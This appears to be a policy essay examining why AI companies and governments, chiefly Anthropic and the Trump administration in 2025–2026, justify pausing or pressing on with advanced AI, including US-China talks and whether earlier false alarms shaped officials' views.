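In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures couldn't keep up. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped that commitment for cases where it has no significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that if only the careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It also said that governments had done less than it hoped, and that its tests often couldn't establish whether a model was dangerous or safe.

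One of these reasons, the ambiguity of the tests, is an example of the evidence dilemma within a single company. The others concern competition. None of the reasons is that an earlier alarm proved false. In his September essay, Amodei also appeals to competition, but with authoritarian states.

Anthropic's policy still contains a trigger of the kind Neustadt and Fineberg wanted for swine flu. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company crosses a threshold when progress is twice as fast as its best sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, thinks it already has. A trigger works poorly when the company that stands to lose from crossing the threshold also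 decides whether it has been crossed.

A company about to sell shares has a lot to lose from a pause. Executives seldom mention this, so their stated reasons probably understate the influence of money. Yet the same executives have asked for laws that would slow every company down. Such laws would appeal to a company that feared only its competitors, but probably not to one that cared only about its own growth.

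Christiano and Amodei both worry about competition with China but draw nearly opposite conclusions. Christiano argues that laboratories should stop improving their methods until they can keep them secret, since China could otherwise steal a superintelligence halfway through its development. The two disagree about whether a lead is worth much to a company that can't protect it.

### What Washington has said

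Before meeting Xi Jinping in September, President Trump said of AI policy, "I want to leave it exactly where it is" (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). Two days later, the United States and China nevertheless agreed to hold regular talks (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Trump then got six technology companies to sign a voluntary safety accord, while still rejecting calls to work with China (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

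At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November he said that the United States opposed "globalist regulation" of AI in any form. He called the technology almost completely good, with some bad elements that need careful management. Afterwards he told a reporter that he was open to reasonable rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent: Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous For Major Military Actions'*. The next day he announced some "joint guardrails" with China, and added that "whoever wins SI wins". (SI, for super intelligence, is his administration's name for AI.)

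The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. The two governments had also discussed a way to warn each other of serious AI incidents, but it was not yet working in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Bessent argued for staying ahead of China partly on safety grounds, describing Chinese models as dangerous and American laboratories as the best defence against them.

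The administration's critics sometimes cite ignored warnings. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, shared his essay and asked how many more warnings lawmakers needed before acting. She wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

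### Whether officials cite old false alarms

In these statements, decision-makers hardly ever mention swine flu, Y2K or any other overreaction from outside AI, while columnists use such examples far more often. The clearest exception concerns failed forecasts about AI itself. After the disappointing release of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, said that the predictions of doom had been wrong. His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that events had now effectively disproved. Lovely reports both remarks in *Neomajni pesimisti napovedujejo pogubo*, a Slovenian version of an article for MIT Technology Review. So at least two officials with influence over policy treated failed alarms as a reason to relax, although many of the forecasts still had years to run.

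Doubt about how AI could cause a catastrophe matters more to researchers and commentators than to the president, who talks mostly about China and money. Marcus says nobody has convincingly explained how a superintelligence would kill every last person.

The reasons people give for acting or waiting are imperfect evidence of their motives. A minister who remembers how Roselyne Bachelot was mocked over her vaccine purchases is unlikely to say so in a speech, and an official may mention China because it sounds better than citing donors' interests. The public record also can't rule out that earlier false alarms made these people harder to frighten.

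In 2025 the administration's advisers played down the danger on the grounds that AGI was not coming soon. By November 2026 the president was calling the technology super intelligence and telling reporters that whoever won it would win everything, yet he still opposed broad binding rules. This change is a rough test, but if the failed forecasts had been the main obstacle to action, a government that now believed in the technology's power should have moved much further than a voluntary accord and some talks with Beijing.
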